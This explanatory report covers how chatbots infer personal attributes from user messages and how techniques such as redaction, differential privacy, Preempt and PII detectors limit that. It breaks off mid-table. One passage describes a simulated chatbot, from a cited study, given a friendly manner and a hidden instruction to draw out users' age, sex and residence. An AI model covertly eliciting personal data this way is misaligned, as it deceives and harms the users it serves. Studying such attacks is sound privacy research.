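# Limiting what chatbots can infer about their users: privacy techniques and how well they work

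## What chatbots can infer, and where protection can be applied

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue text and answer questions about it. The model usually runs on the provider's computers, which receive each question in readable form. Those questions often include details about people's work, health, relationships and money. Language models can also use wording and context to infer facts that users never typed. Privacy techniques for chatbots try to limit what an observer learns about users, whether stated or inferred. Most of these techniques have a drawback, because a chatbot that knows less about the user often gives worse answers. Researchers therefore judge a technique by how much an observer can still infer and how useful the answers remain.

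### What one message gives away

Take this message to a chatbot:

> I'm 34, on band 6 in Leeds, newly diagnosed with type 1 diabetes. How should I eat around night shifts on the ward?

The user states an age, a pay band, a city, a recent diagnosis and a pattern of night work on a ward. These are disclosures, personal facts in the user's own words. The user doesn't name a job, employer or salary, but anyone who knows British hospitals can infer all three. "Band 6" belongs to Agenda for Change, the pay system of the National Health Service (NHS). According to Caring For Care's *NHS Nursing Pay Bands 2026*, it covers almost all NHS staff except doctors, dentists and very senior managers. So the user is very probably not a doctor and is most likely a nurse, though they could also be a midwife.

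A public table then gives the salary range. NHS Employers' *Pay scales for 2026/27* (2026) lists band 6 basic pay, from 1 April 2026, at £39,959 on entry, £42,170 after two years and £48,117 after three more. These figures could still change a little, because NHS Employers' *NHS PRB pay award announcement 2026* (2026) mentions talks that may bring some staff further rises, backdated to the same day. Working out a job and a pay range from a message that states neither is an example of attribute inference.

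The user almost certainly works for the NHS and is probably a nurse. An attacker might also guess that the user is a woman, because most British nurses are women, and would usually be right without having learned anything else about this user.

To answer the question, the chatbot needs to know that the user has type 1 diabetes, was recently diagnosed, and works night shifts. The ward helps slightly, since it suggests hours on one's feet and unreliable breaks. Age hardly matters once the chatbot knows the user is an adult, and the pay band and city are irrelevant. A user who left those details out would get much the same advice without revealing their pay range. But the diagnosis, the most sensitive fact in the message, has to stay because the question is about it.

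*PromptPET* (Yang and Iqbal, 2026), a study of software that disguises chatbot messages, illustrates this with a user who has just been diagnosed with depression and wants a therapist nearby. A tool that masks the user's age and town leaves the diagnosis visible. Even if the tool also removes the word "depression", the request for a therapist still reveals it. These tools mostly look for personally identifiable information (PII), which means details that point to a particular person, such as names, addresses and account numbers. The Leeds message contains very little PII.

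Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Beyond Memorization* that language models can infer personal attributes at scale. They hand-labelled attributes such as age, income and location for 520 public Reddit profiles, then asked nine models to guess them. The first guess of GPT-4, the strongest of the nine, matched the label 85.5% of the time. In one illustrative comment, the writer complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly guessed Melbourne. A commercial tool that removed places, ages, dates and organisations cut GPT-4's accuracy on location from about 86% to about 55%. The researchers based the labels on their own reading of the profiles, so these scores measure agreement with careful human readers, who can make the same mistakes as a model.

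The study is now dated. Its accuracy figures rose with model size, from 51% for a small version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest, and later models are much stronger than any of the nine in the study. Methods have also advanced. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a system that used the same model, GPT-4, as an agent and drew an average of 86 attributes from each Reddit user's posts.

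### Who might draw the inference

The provider is the obvious party to make these inferences, because in an ordinary service it must read a message to answer it. Most research on protecting messages assumes a provider that is "honest but curious", meaning that it answers properly and does not tamper with the conversation, but learns whatever it can from the text. Such a provider would give the Leeds user sound advice about carbohydrates and insulin, but would also record "nurse, Leeds, diabetes, about £40,000 to £48,000". Yang and Iqbal model a provider that sorts such facts into a standard list of audience categories from the advertising industry.

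The assumption is convenient and fairly mild, but it excludes chatbots that try to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues simulated one, giving it a friendly public manner and a hidden instruction to find out the user's age, sex and place of residence. Other chatbots played the users and were instructed not to reveal this information. Over 224 conversations based on 20 invented profiles, the first chatbot guessed right 59.2% of the time. Because chatbots played both sides, the result shows that the attack is feasible but is weaker evidence of how often it would work on real people.

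Yang and Iqbal also exclude the case of a provider that combines clues from many protected messages sent from one account. That is probably the more serious omission for ordinary users. Somebody who hides the word "Leeds" today may ask next week about parking at a named hospital, and even a provider with no bad intent would hold both messages.

An outsider can also draw inferences from stored logs. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, list the ways conversations leave the platform: companies share them with researchers, release them as public datasets, keep them under court orders and prepare them for advertising, usually after removing names and other explicit identifiers. A thief could obtain them too. The outsider cannot ask follow-up questions and may lack the account details, but may hold months of conversation and has no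 deadline. A log that resists analysis by the models of 2026 may later be analyzed with those of 2030. Even after a conversation is deleted, copies can survive in human-review or safety systems, as Yang and Iqbal note.

The assistant itself can also reveal personal information. Many chatbots now have a memory, a store of facts and summaries from earlier conversations that shapes later answers. The provider runs the memory, but other people may see what it contains. For example, a question about holiday packing may bring up a reminder about insulin in front of whoever is looking at the screen. Some services also let users transfer their memory, including the inferences in it, to a competitor.

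### Where protection can go

The three places to apply protection are the user's device, the provider's system and the stored logs. Where a technique is applied largely determines whom it can stop from inferring things about the user.

Changes made on the user's device happen before anyone else sees the text, so in principle they protect against the provider, anyone who later holds the logs, and the chatbot's memory. Yang and Iqbal favour this approach because it doesn't need cooperation from the provider, which may be the party the user is worried about. It does require capable software on the device (in their design, a language model small enough to run locally), and any mistake in what that software removes affects the answer.

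Protection inside the provider's system lets the model work on the full message while restricting who else can see it, so answer quality need not suffer. However, the user has to trust the design and has few ways to check it from outside.

Cleaning the logs doesn't affect the user's conversation, because the chatbot has already answered. It also doesn't stop the provider from receiving the original text. If a company removes "Leeds" from an archive before giving it to a university, the university doesn't receive that detail, but the company already has.

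The main techniques divide up as follows, with the Leeds message as the example.

| Technique | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Device or logs | Software deletes a detail or puts a placeholder in its place, so that "Leeds" becomes "[CITY]". |
| Pseudonymisation | Device | Software sends a false detail, say "Bristol", and swaps "Leeds" back into the answer. |
| Abstraction | Device or logs | Software makes a detail vaguer, so that "34" becomes "in my thirties" and "Leeds" becomes "England". |
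| Data minimisation | Device | The user, or software acting for the user, sends only what the task needs, here the new diagnosis and the night shifts. |
| Differential privacy (DP) | Device or logs | Software adds a measured amount of randomness, which puts a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about the input. |
| Adversarial anonymisation | Device or logs | A model plays the attacker and guesses "nurse", a rewriting step blurs the clue ("ward" becomes "workplace"), and the cycle repeats until the guess fails. |
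| Decoy text | Device | Software mixes plausible false details into the message and filters their effects out of the answer. |
| Sealed computing | Provider's system | The device encrypts the message for hardware whose operator cannot read what it processes. |

Redaction is the most familiar of these, but a tool can remove every identifier it was built to find and still leave an observer plenty of information for building a profile. Yang and Iqbal found that after PII was redacted, a profiler could still attach an average of 1.93 advertising labels to each message. This average doesn't measure how damaging the labels would be, since an interest in gardening counts as much as an illness.

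### Measuring what is left

A bare accuracy figure says little about how well a technique works. Suppose an attacker reads protected messages and correctly tells nurses from other hospital staff 65% of the time. If half the people in the test are nurses, a coin would manage 50%. That 50% is the base rate, the success an attacker would have without seeing the text. The useful quantity is the attacker's gain over the base rate, and how much of that gain survives protection:

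**residual inference risk = (success on protected text − base rate) ÷ (success on raw text − base rate)**

In an invented example, an attacker scores 0.80 on the raw messages, 0.65 on the protected ones, and 0.50 without reading any. The residual risk is (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.5, so protection has removed half of what the attacker gained by reading. A value of 0 would mean that the protected text no longer helps the attacker, and a value of 1 that protection did not reduce the attacker's gain.

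The base rate makes a large difference. If the attacker's success rate again falls from 0.80 to 0.65, but there are many possible occupations and a blind guess succeeds only one time in ten, the residual risk is 0.55 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.79. The same fifteen-point drop now removes only about a fifth of the attacker's gain over blind guessing. For the Reddit location result, assuming a blind guess would succeed 5% of the time, the fall from 86% to 55% leaves a residual risk of roughly 0.62.

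The number is undefined if the attacker gained nothing from the raw text, because the denominator is then zero. It can also be negative if decoys make the attacker do worse than a blind guess, but an attacker who noticed this would ignore the text and guess blind. The base rate depends on who is guessing. A provider that can see the user's internet address already has some idea of the city, so hiding "Leeds" takes less away from the provider than from a stranger with a copy of the log. The result applies only to the attacker and attribute tested, and a stronger model may find clues in the protected text that a weaker one missed.

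### The legal background

European law limits how much personal data an organisation may use and defines when data stops being personal. The principle of data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose at hand. Britain has kept the same wording, and its regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to identify the minimum they need and hold no more. The duty falls on the organisation, so the Leeds user breaks no rule by mentioning a pay band. Users can apply the principle themselves through the technique also called data minimisation, before the provider receives their data.

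The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, so companies have a strong reason to describe their logs as anonymous. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European privacy regulators, set out three risks to check for when deciding whether data is anonymous. *Singling out* means isolating one person's records in a dataset. *Linkability* means connecting two records about the same person or group. *Inference* means deducing the value of one attribute, with significant probability, from the values of others. The Working Party's opinion cites the example of AOL, an internet company that in 2006 released twenty million search terms from more than 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their user IDs. Some of those users were identified from their searches.

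The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the Working Party's successor, is revising the tests, which its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) call No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. The EDPB adopted the guidelines on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation, with comments due by 30 October, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026). Data that passes all three tests counts as anonymous. If it fails one, it is examined more closely and may still be found anonymous.

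A log containing the Leeds message would probably fail the first test if no other user in it had that combination of age, band, city and illness. It would fail the linkage test if another source, perhaps a post in a diabetes forum, let a reader match those details to the same person.

The inference test changed the most. Under the draft, an inference counts against anonymity only if it is "specific" and "meaningful". It must concern one identifiable person, be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and depend on the data in question. Conclusions that anyone could reach from general knowledge do not count. The EDPB gives the example of guessing that Connor likes green from the statement "Green is a popular colour", which is not about Connor. Where nobody can trace how a conclusion came about, the draft proposes removing the person's records from the original dataset, anonymising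 the rest in the same way, and checking whether the inference still works. If it does, it came from the population at large.

This resembles subtracting a base rate, but a good residual-risk score would not settle the legal question. The score is an average over many users, while under the draft an attack can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. The draft does make an exception when an attacker gets one salary right among many and cannot tell which one. That attack does not count as a success under the inference test.

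Anonymity can also depend on who holds the data. In *Anonymous to whom?*, Slaughter and May describe this as the most significant change from the 2014 opinion. A provider with the Leeds user's account details holds personal data, but an independent research institute with a cleaned copy and no realistic way to trace the user might not. What counts as realistic is changing, however. Most known re-identification methods already run on ordinary computers, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make them cheaper and quicker.

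The definition of personal data, on which all this depends, has also been in dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have narrowed it. The member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* for the privacy association IAPP. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position then, and negotiations could not begin until it did.

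## What mathematical guarantees cover: differential privacy and encrypted details

A residual-risk score holds only for the attacker tested. Differential privacy (DP) limits in advance how much any attacker can learn from a protected text, regardless of the attacker's model or what else they know about the user. This is useful for messages that may stay in a log for years. The strength of the guarantee depends on the size of the limit and whether it applies to the whole message, one word or one number.

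### How differential privacy limits inference

In *local* differential privacy, the user's device adds randomness before it sends anything. (A provider can also add randomness to statistics about many users, but by then it has received their messages.) A randomised program M satisfies the definition with privacy budget ε if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set of outputs O,

**Pr[M(x) in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) in O]**

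Here x is what the user typed, and x′ is anything else they might have typed. M(x) is the output the device sends, which can differ each time the program runs. O is any set of possible outputs, Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. If ε is 0, the two probabilities must be equal, so the output carries no information about the input. As ε grows, the output can reveal more about the input.

A device might report a single fact, such as whether the user has diabetes. With ε = 1, it can send the true answer 73% of the time and the false one 27% of the time, because 73 is about e times 27. If the provider initially estimates that 10% of such users have diabetes, it would expect 100 of 1,000 users to have it and about 73 of those to send "yes". About 242 of the 900 users without diabetes would also send "yes". A "yes" therefore raises the provider's estimate that a user has diabetes from 10%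 to 73 in 315, or about 23%.

The same limit holds for every program that meets the definition: seeing the output can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. A 10% suspicion means odds of 1 to 9, which gives these ceilings:

| ε | The odds can grow by a factor of | A 10% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 69% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.96% |

Differential privacy limits only what an attacker learns from the output. An attacker who already guesses that a British nurse is a woman can still make that guess, and it doesn't count as a privacy loss.

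This definition suits yes-or-no facts better than it suits language. It requires the outputs for any two words to look alike, however unrelated the words are, so "diabetes" must have some real chance of turning into "carburettor". Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, avoided this by borrowing a looser version from research on hiding people's locations. Metric differential privacy brings in a distance d between inputs:

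**Pr[M(x) in O] ≤ e^(ε·d(x,x′)) · Pr[M(x′) in O]**

The closer two inputs are, the more similar their outputs must be. If the inputs are ages, d is the gap in years and ε = 1, an attacker's odds can grow by a factor of 2.7 between 34 and 35, and by a factor of 22,000 between 34 and 44. The method therefore hides the exact age but lets the provider see the approximate age.

An ε under the metric definition can't be compared with an ε under the ordinary definition, or with one based on a different distance measure. For a salary, ε = 1 per pound would shift the figure by a few pounds, which gives no meaningful protection. With ε = 1 per thousand pounds, the shift would be a few thousand pounds.

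### Replacing words at random

To apply metric DP to words, software needs a way to measure the distance between them. It uses a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers, often 50 or 300, that work like map coordinates. Words that people use in similar ways have similar coordinates.

The method of Feyisetan and colleagues, calibrated perturbation, handles one word at a time:

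1. The device looks up the word's coordinates.
2. It picks a random direction and a random length, and moves that far from the word. The average length is the number of coordinates divided by ε, so a smaller budget means a longer move.
3. It sends whichever dictionary word lies nearest to the new position. Sometimes that is the original word.

Feyisetan and colleagues' method replaced "hockey" with "futsal" and "broomball" when the noise was strong, and with "goaltender" and "nhl" when it was weaker. When they trained software to sort film reviews into positive and negative, the replacements reduced its performance by less than 2%. Of the three tasks they tried, performance fell most on answering questions about insurance, which suggests the method may work less well for chatbots.

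SanText, by Yue, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization*, skips the move through space. It draws a replacement y for the word x directly from the dictionary, with probability

**Pr[M(x) = y] = C · e^(−ε·d(x,y)/2)**

where C is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Near neighbours are the likeliest draws. The exponent uses only half of ε because C also depends on x, and that dependence can use up the other half.

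On a film-review test where guessing scores 50%, classifiers reached 51% on SanText's output at ε = 1, 58% at ε = 2 and 84% at ε = 3, compared with 93% on the original text. Calibrated perturbation reached only 53% at ε = 3. A variant called SanText+ reached 78% at the strictest setting, ε = 1, by treating only the rarer words as sensitive and usually leaving common ones unchanged. *A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2022) gives each word its own short list of possible replacements. The method can then use the ordinary definition of differential privacy, but that definition's limit can hold only between words that share a list. If "Leeds" can become "Bradford" and "diabetes" can't, then seeing "Bradford" in the output rules out "diabetes" as the original word.

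Classifying reviews is an easy test for these methods because changing "dreadful" to "awful" still leaves a bad review bad. Changing "type 2 diabetes" to "type 1" in a question to a chatbot can lead to advice that is wrong for the user.

The bigger problem for this report is that metric DP's guarantee concerns which exact word the user typed, while the method is designed to preserve the word's approximate meaning, which is often enough to infer the user's attributes. If "ward" becomes "clinic" and "shifts" becomes "rota", an attacker can still guess that the user works in a hospital.

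### How budgets add up

When a device makes several random releases about the same user, their privacy budgets add up. This rule, called composition, turns a guarantee for each word into a guarantee for the whole message. For example, a text with n words at ε = 3 each has a total budget of 3n (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025, *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*).

A message of 30 words, slightly longer than the Leeds one, therefore has a budget of 90. The factor e^90 is about 10^39, so an attacker could start with a one-in-a-billion suspicion and end up practically certain without exceeding the limit. In the metric version, the exponent is ε times the sum of the distances between the words, but the effect is the same. With a total of 90, the mathematical guarantee no longer rules out that someone can read the message, though it doesn't prove that anyone can,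 since composition gives the worst case. The user therefore has to rely on experiments, as with any other technique. Replacing words one for one also reveals the exact length of the message and leaves clues in the surrounding words from which language models can sometimes recover the original meaning.

Splitting a total privacy budget of 3 evenly across 30 words would leave 0.1 for each. Under the ordinary definition of differential privacy, each replacement word would then be close to a random draw from the dictionary.

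Some methods work on the prompt as a whole. DP-Prompt, which Saiteja Utpala and colleagues proposed in 2023, asks a language model to paraphrase the message. The model scores every possible next word and draws one at random, with better odds for higher scores. DP-Prompt limits the scores to a fixed range, so that no input can make any word overwhelmingly likely. Each word then uses a privacy budget of twice the width of that range divided by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. With a range of 10 and a temperature of 1, a word uses 20 and a 20-word paraphrase uses 400. The output reads far better than SanText's, but the budgets still add up word by word. In *Prϵϵmpt* (2025), Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues criticise paraphrasing methods because the noise they need grows with the length of the text and makes the answers worse.

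InferDPT, which Meng Tong and colleagues also proposed in 2023, is designed on the assumption that the protected prompt will be poor. The device replaces words at random and sends the result to a large remote model. A smaller model on the device then uses the remote reply and the original prompt to write the final answer.

Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest having a language model rewrite the garbled text that word-level methods produce before the device releases it. In their experiments, this always made the text much more coherent, and in some settings it also improved privacy. The rewriting doesn't add to the total budget of 90, because the limit also covers anything computed from the protected text alone, but it doesn't reduce that total either.

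### Why a strong guarantee makes answers vague

If a method did achieve a small privacy budget for the whole message, the same limit would cover the reply, because the chatbot computes the reply from the protected prompt. Two users with entirely different questions would then have similar chances of getting any given reply.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, each needing a different reply, and let p be the chance that a user gets a suitable one. By the definition, the reply to any one user must have at least a p/e^ε chance of suiting each of the 1,000 questions. Those chances can't add up to more than 1, so p can't be more than e^ε/1,000. With ε = 3, a user has at most a 2% chance of getting a suitable reply. Raising p to 90% requires an ε of at least 6.8, and at 6.8 a 10% suspicion about what the user asked can rise to 99%.

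A chatbot that reliably answers a question has received enough information to identify it. The calculation wouldn't apply to a reply that covered all 1,000 questions at once, but few people would want to read such a long reply. It also doesn't apply to metric DP, which only weakly limits how well the provider can tell very different questions apart, and so lets the provider learn the topic.

This argument covers the reply only as it leaves the provider. The user's device still holds the original message and can put details back. In PP-TS, an early system that *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes, one module removes sensitive details, a second calls the remote model, and a third restores the details. The final reply can therefore be more specific than anything the provider could write.

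Restoring the real detail corrects some answers but not others, depending on how the answer uses it. A letter to Ms Shah can be sent for translation as a letter to Ms Jones, and the right name restored afterwards. An early draft by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues includes cases where this doesn't work. One user asks which bank issued a credit card. Given a false card number, the chatbot names Capital One instead of Bank of America, and restoring the real number doesn't correct the bank. Another user asks for 5% interest on $51,300, and the false figure of $1,300 produces $65 instead of $2,565. The device could redo this calculation with the real figure, but it would then be answering the question itself.

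Medical advice is harder still. If the device replaced "diabetes" with "asthma" and changed the word back in the reply, the user would get asthma advice labeled as diabetes advice. A local model like InferDPT's could rewrite the reply properly, but only if it had enough information about diabetes, in which case the user has less need of the remote model. So the objection holds for details that the answer merely repeats, but not for details that determine the answer, unless the device can adjust the answer to fit them.

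### Preempt: encrypting some details and blurring others

Preempt, a system that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, uses this difference. It runs on the user's device and protects individual details in the prompt, leaving the other words readable.

First, a recognition model called a type annotator marks the sensitive details and labels each with a type. The label depends on context, so "53" is an age in "My age is 53 years" but a street number in "53 Broadway Street". Preempt then sorts the details into two groups.

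The first group contains details whose content shouldn't affect the answer, such as names, phone numbers and card numbers. Preempt replaces these using format-preserving encryption, which uses a secret key to turn a value into another valid-looking value of the same kind. For example, the US Social Security number 055-46-6168 might become 569-83-4469. For names, the software uses lists of 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames to turn a full name into a six-digit number, encrypts that number, and looks up the result in the lists to get a false name. An attacker without the key can't tell the false value from a random one. But the encryption is deterministic, so a person's name always becomes the same false name, which a provider could use to link messages.

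The second group consists of numbers that do affect the answer, such as ages and salaries. Preempt uses metric DP to replace each true value x with a random value i, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−ε·|x−i|/2). In the translation tests, ages could range from 10 to 99 and ε was 1. At that setting, a 34-year-old's age is sent unchanged about 24% of the time and is within five years of the true age about 94% of the time.

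That keeps the answers useful but hides little. To get the ordinary ε = 1 guarantee between any two ages up to 20 years apart, a user would have to set ε to 0.05 per year. Preempt would then send an age within five years of 34 only about one time in five.

If a prompt contains several such numbers, Preempt divides the budget equally among them. It can use less of the budget when it has a record of how the numbers are related. For example, it might replace a monthly salary of $5,000 with $5,200, then calculate the annual salary from the false figure as $62,400. The budget covers only one prompt, so if someone mentions their age in ten messages, Preempt makes ten separate random draws, which the provider can average to estimate the real age.

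When the answer arrives, the annotator marks the details in it and the device decrypts those in the first group. It leaves the blurred numbers as they are because Preempt stores only the key, not the original numbers. If the chatbot introduces a name that wasn't in the prompt, the device may "decrypt" that too and produce nonsense, unless the user supplies the original prompt for comparison.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define privacy through a game, as cryptographers often do:

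1. An attacker writes two prompts.
2. The device picks one by a coin toss, protects it and shows the attacker the result.
3. The attacker guesses which prompt it was.

The attacker's advantage is twice the probability of winning, minus 1, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attacker who always wins. The two prompts the attacker submits must have the same *leakage*. A leakage function lists everything that the protection openly reveals. If a tool redacts the age in "My age is 26", the leakage is "My age is [ ]". With encryption, it may also include the length of the hidden value.

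This rule determines what the guarantee covers. Preempt sends every unmarked word unchanged, so the two prompts must match on all of those words. The game can test whether an attacker can tell one name from another or 34 from 35, but not whether the attacker can tell a nurse from a teacher by the rest of the sentence, because two such prompts would have different leakage, which the rules forbid.

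The main theorem also has a flaw as printed. It caps the attacker's advantage at e^(l·ε) plus a negligible amount, where l is the largest gap between corresponding numbers in the two prompts. The cap is always at least 1, which is already the largest possible advantage, so it rules nothing out. The metric-DP limit on each number still holds and is more useful. At ε = 1, an attacker who initially considers 34 and 35 equally likely can be right at most 73% of the time. For 34 and 44, the limit is 99.995%.

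### What Preempt costs in answer quality

The experiments covered four tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, a model that newer ones have since overtaken.

Preempt reduced translation quality very little. When GPT-4o translated English sentences containing names into German, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.287 to 0.278. Papillon, a system in which a local model writes a substitute prompt without the personal details, scored 0.175. Preempt's substitutions did cause small changes, such as when one translation program rearranged a German sentence after a girl's age was changed from 9 to 11, though not after it was changed to 12.

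In the retrieval tests, the model correctly answered every question about facts in short invented texts, such as which of two credit cards had the higher balance or when an order would arrive. Accuracy depended on the encryption format. On 31 such questions, it fell to 71% when the researchers replaced details with random strings and to 77% when they used values of the wrong length. The test sets were small and GPT-4 wrote them, so the perfect score shows only that the method can work on tidy material.

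The financial test was harder because it required calculations across several questions about company reports. Preempt added noise to every figure except the years. The median error in the answers was 40% at ε = 0.1, about 4% at ε = 1 and about 2% at ε = 2. A quarter of the answers at ε = 1 were off by 99% or more, but without any protection the worst quarter were off by more than twelve times the correct value. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the noise makes the model more stable, but they also say that some of the questions were underspecified, and the medians are more reliable than these extreme errors.

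In a test on long documents, GPT-4o answered questions about summaries of books and films, each about 530 words long, in which Preempt had encrypted the characters' names. After the names in its answers were decrypted, the answers had a similarity of 0.934 to those it gave for the original text. Without decryption, the similarity was 0.523. So restoring details on the device works well when the details are names in a story.

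These tests measure how good the answers were and how many details the annotator found. They don't measure what a model could still infer from the protected text. For example, a model trained on text about a famous novel might recognise the novel from the plot in a summary, even with every name changed.

### The Leeds message

Preempt can do little for the user from the previous section. It would blur the age, so 34 might go out as 36. It couldn't encrypt "Leeds" in the usual way, because format-preserving encryption needs a large set of possible values. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say even the list of 195 countries is too short, and they are looking for a metric-DP method for such cases. "Band 6" doesn't fit any of the types they list. The "1" in "type 1 diabetes" must stay unchanged, because blurring it could turn the question into one about type 2. A user can tell Preempt to leave a particular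 value alone, but the researchers haven't yet automated that choice.

The provider would probably receive something like this:

> I'm 36, on band 6 in Leeds, newly diagnosed with type 1 diabetes. How should I eat around night shifts on the ward?

The answer would be about as good as before, since a two-year difference in age doesn't affect advice for an adult. The inferences would also be about as accurate, because Preempt leaves "band 6" and "ward" unchanged. The residual inference risk for occupation and pay is therefore practically 1.

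Roy Chowdhury and colleagues limit Preempt to details that are sensitive on their own and leave inference from context to future work. Their example of the latter is "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage", which is sensitive even though no single word in it is. Preempt would help much more if the user added a full name and a phone number to the Leeds message, because it could encrypt both and restore them in the answer.

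Preempt also protects only the details that its annotator finds, and it sends the rest in readable form. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues count the missed details as leakage, so their theorem still holds. In their translation comparison, the annotator found 97% of the distinct personal values, compared with 71% for Papillon. In the longer summaries, it found 92% of the names, and those it missed included unusual ones such as "Co-tan".

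## How well redaction tools find personal details

Redaction tools, including Preempt, must find a personal detail before they can hide it. Researchers usually test this step by running the tools on texts in which people or models have labelled the personal details. The scores show how often the tools miss names, numbers and passwords.

### From detection to restoration

A redaction tool for chatbot messages usually works in four steps:

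1. It finds the personal details in the message.
2. It replaces each one, using the same replacement whenever a detail recurs, so that the chatbot can tell that two mentions of [PERSON_1] mean one person.
3. It stores each detail beside its replacement in a table on the user's device.
4. When the answer arrives, it uses the table to put the real details back.

Pattern matching finds details with a fixed format, such as email addresses and card numbers. Named entity recognition uses a model trained to mark people, places and organisations, including names that were not in its training data. A small language model can use the rest of the sentence to judge whether ten digits are a phone number or an order number. Many tools combine methods. Presidio, an open-source tool originally developed by Microsoft, uses patterns for numbers and entity recognition for names. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026),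 which compares Presidio with patterns alone and with two mixtures, notes that such machine-learning tools need more processor time and take seconds to load.

Restoration can also fail, for example if the chatbot rewords a replacement so that it no longer matches the table. *SurrogateShield* (2026) therefore measures both how many messages reach the provider with a real detail in them and how many final answers still contain a false one.

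The replacement can take three forms, shown here on the first part of the Leeds message:

| Replacement | What the provider receives |
|---|---|
| Placeholder | I'm [AGE], on band 6 in [CITY], newly diagnosed with type 1 diabetes. |
| Realistic substitute | I'm 36, on band 6 in Bristol, newly diagnosed with type 1 diabetes. |
| Abstraction | I'm in my thirties, on a middle pay band in England, newly diagnosed with type 1 diabetes. |

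A placeholder shows the chatbot that a detail is missing and what type of detail it is. A substitute reads more naturally but, as with the false credit card number, can lead to a wrong answer that restoration doesn't correct. Abstraction keeps the message true and needs no restoration, but it reveals more.

Ma, Wu and Yan (2026), in *BodhiPromptShield*, compared abstraction, placeholders and substitutes on 200 tasks for an agent, a model that uses tools such as email to carry out tasks. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 3, the agent scored 2.42 with no protection, 2.27 with abstraction, 2.21 with placeholders and 1.69 with substitutes. But abstraction left 12.9% of exact identifiers in the agent's final action, hardly fewer than the 13.7% with no protection. Placeholders left 3.1% and substitutes 2.1%. The test of substitutes used a different detector, so the type of replacement may not explain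 all of the difference.

### Precision, recall and the odds of a clean text

Suppose a text contains 25 personal details, and a tool masks 30 passages, of which 24 are personal details and six are harmless.

**recall = details found ÷ details present = 24 ÷ 25 = 96%**

**precision = details found ÷ passages masked = 24 ÷ 30 = 80%**

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 87%**

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is convenient for ranking tools but doesn't suit privacy. Recall matters most because the user can't take back a missed detail once it has reached the provider. If a needless mask makes the answer worse, the user can see that and try again. Recall alone isn't enough, though, since a tool could reach 100% recall by masking every word.

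Even a tool with high recall misses at least one detail in many texts. If it finds each detail with probability 0.96, and misses are independent, the chance that it finds all 25 details in a text is 0.96^25, or about 36%. At 98% recall the chance rises to 60%, and a 95% chance of missing nothing would require 99.8% recall. Real misses are not independent, because a tool that fails to recognise an unusual name will often fail at every mention of it. This makes texts with no misses more common than these figures, but it concentrates the failures on particular people.

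### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter on 22 April as a free model that anyone can run and modify. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it can run on a laptop or in a web browser. OpenAI converted a text-generating model into one that labels all the tokens in a single pass, using the words on both sides of each. A final step picks the most plausible sequence of labels, so the model masks a whole address rather than scattered parts of it.

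Privacy Filter's eight categories are people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. None covers jobs, pay or illnesses. In the Leeds message, the filter would mask at most "Leeds", because its address category includes locations.

In the model card, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) report token-level scores of 94% precision, 98% recall and 96% F1 on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of synthetic texts. They also report scores by language, which appear to be based on whole details rather than tokens. Recall for English is 96.5%, close to the figure in the calculation above.

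OpenAI also reports an F1 of 97.4% after correcting the test's labels. To correct them, a language model reviewed passages that Privacy Filter had masked without a matching label, and excluded those it judged to be real personal details. The researchers also tried checking labelled details that the filter had missed, but dropped this check because the language model agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time. So the main correction could raise precision but could not uncover further misses.

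The filter did much worse on short texts that gave no clue to the type of detail. Recall was 86% when a clue came before the detail, as in "This is my home landline number", 71% when it came after and 58% when there was none. (Another table in the model card gives 96%, without explanation, for what seem to be the same English examples with the clue first.) Without clues, the filter found 96% of email addresses but only 32% of phone numbers and 36% of secrets, so it gives poor protection to a user who pastes a password into a chat without saying what it is.

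Privacy Filter can also mask too much. In OpenAI's demonstration, it removes a product's launch date from a business email, although the date category is meant for dates that identify a private person. A chatbot asked to plan the launch would need that date. OpenAI describes the filter as one part of a larger privacy system, not as an anonymisation tool. It recommends human review for sensitive medical, legal and financial work.

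### Comparing tools on the same text

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran several detectors without further training on the same English texts. GLiNER is an open model that takes a list of categories in plain words, such as "person name", and looks for those. The scores are F1 and require the tool to mark exactly the right characters:

| Test texts | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
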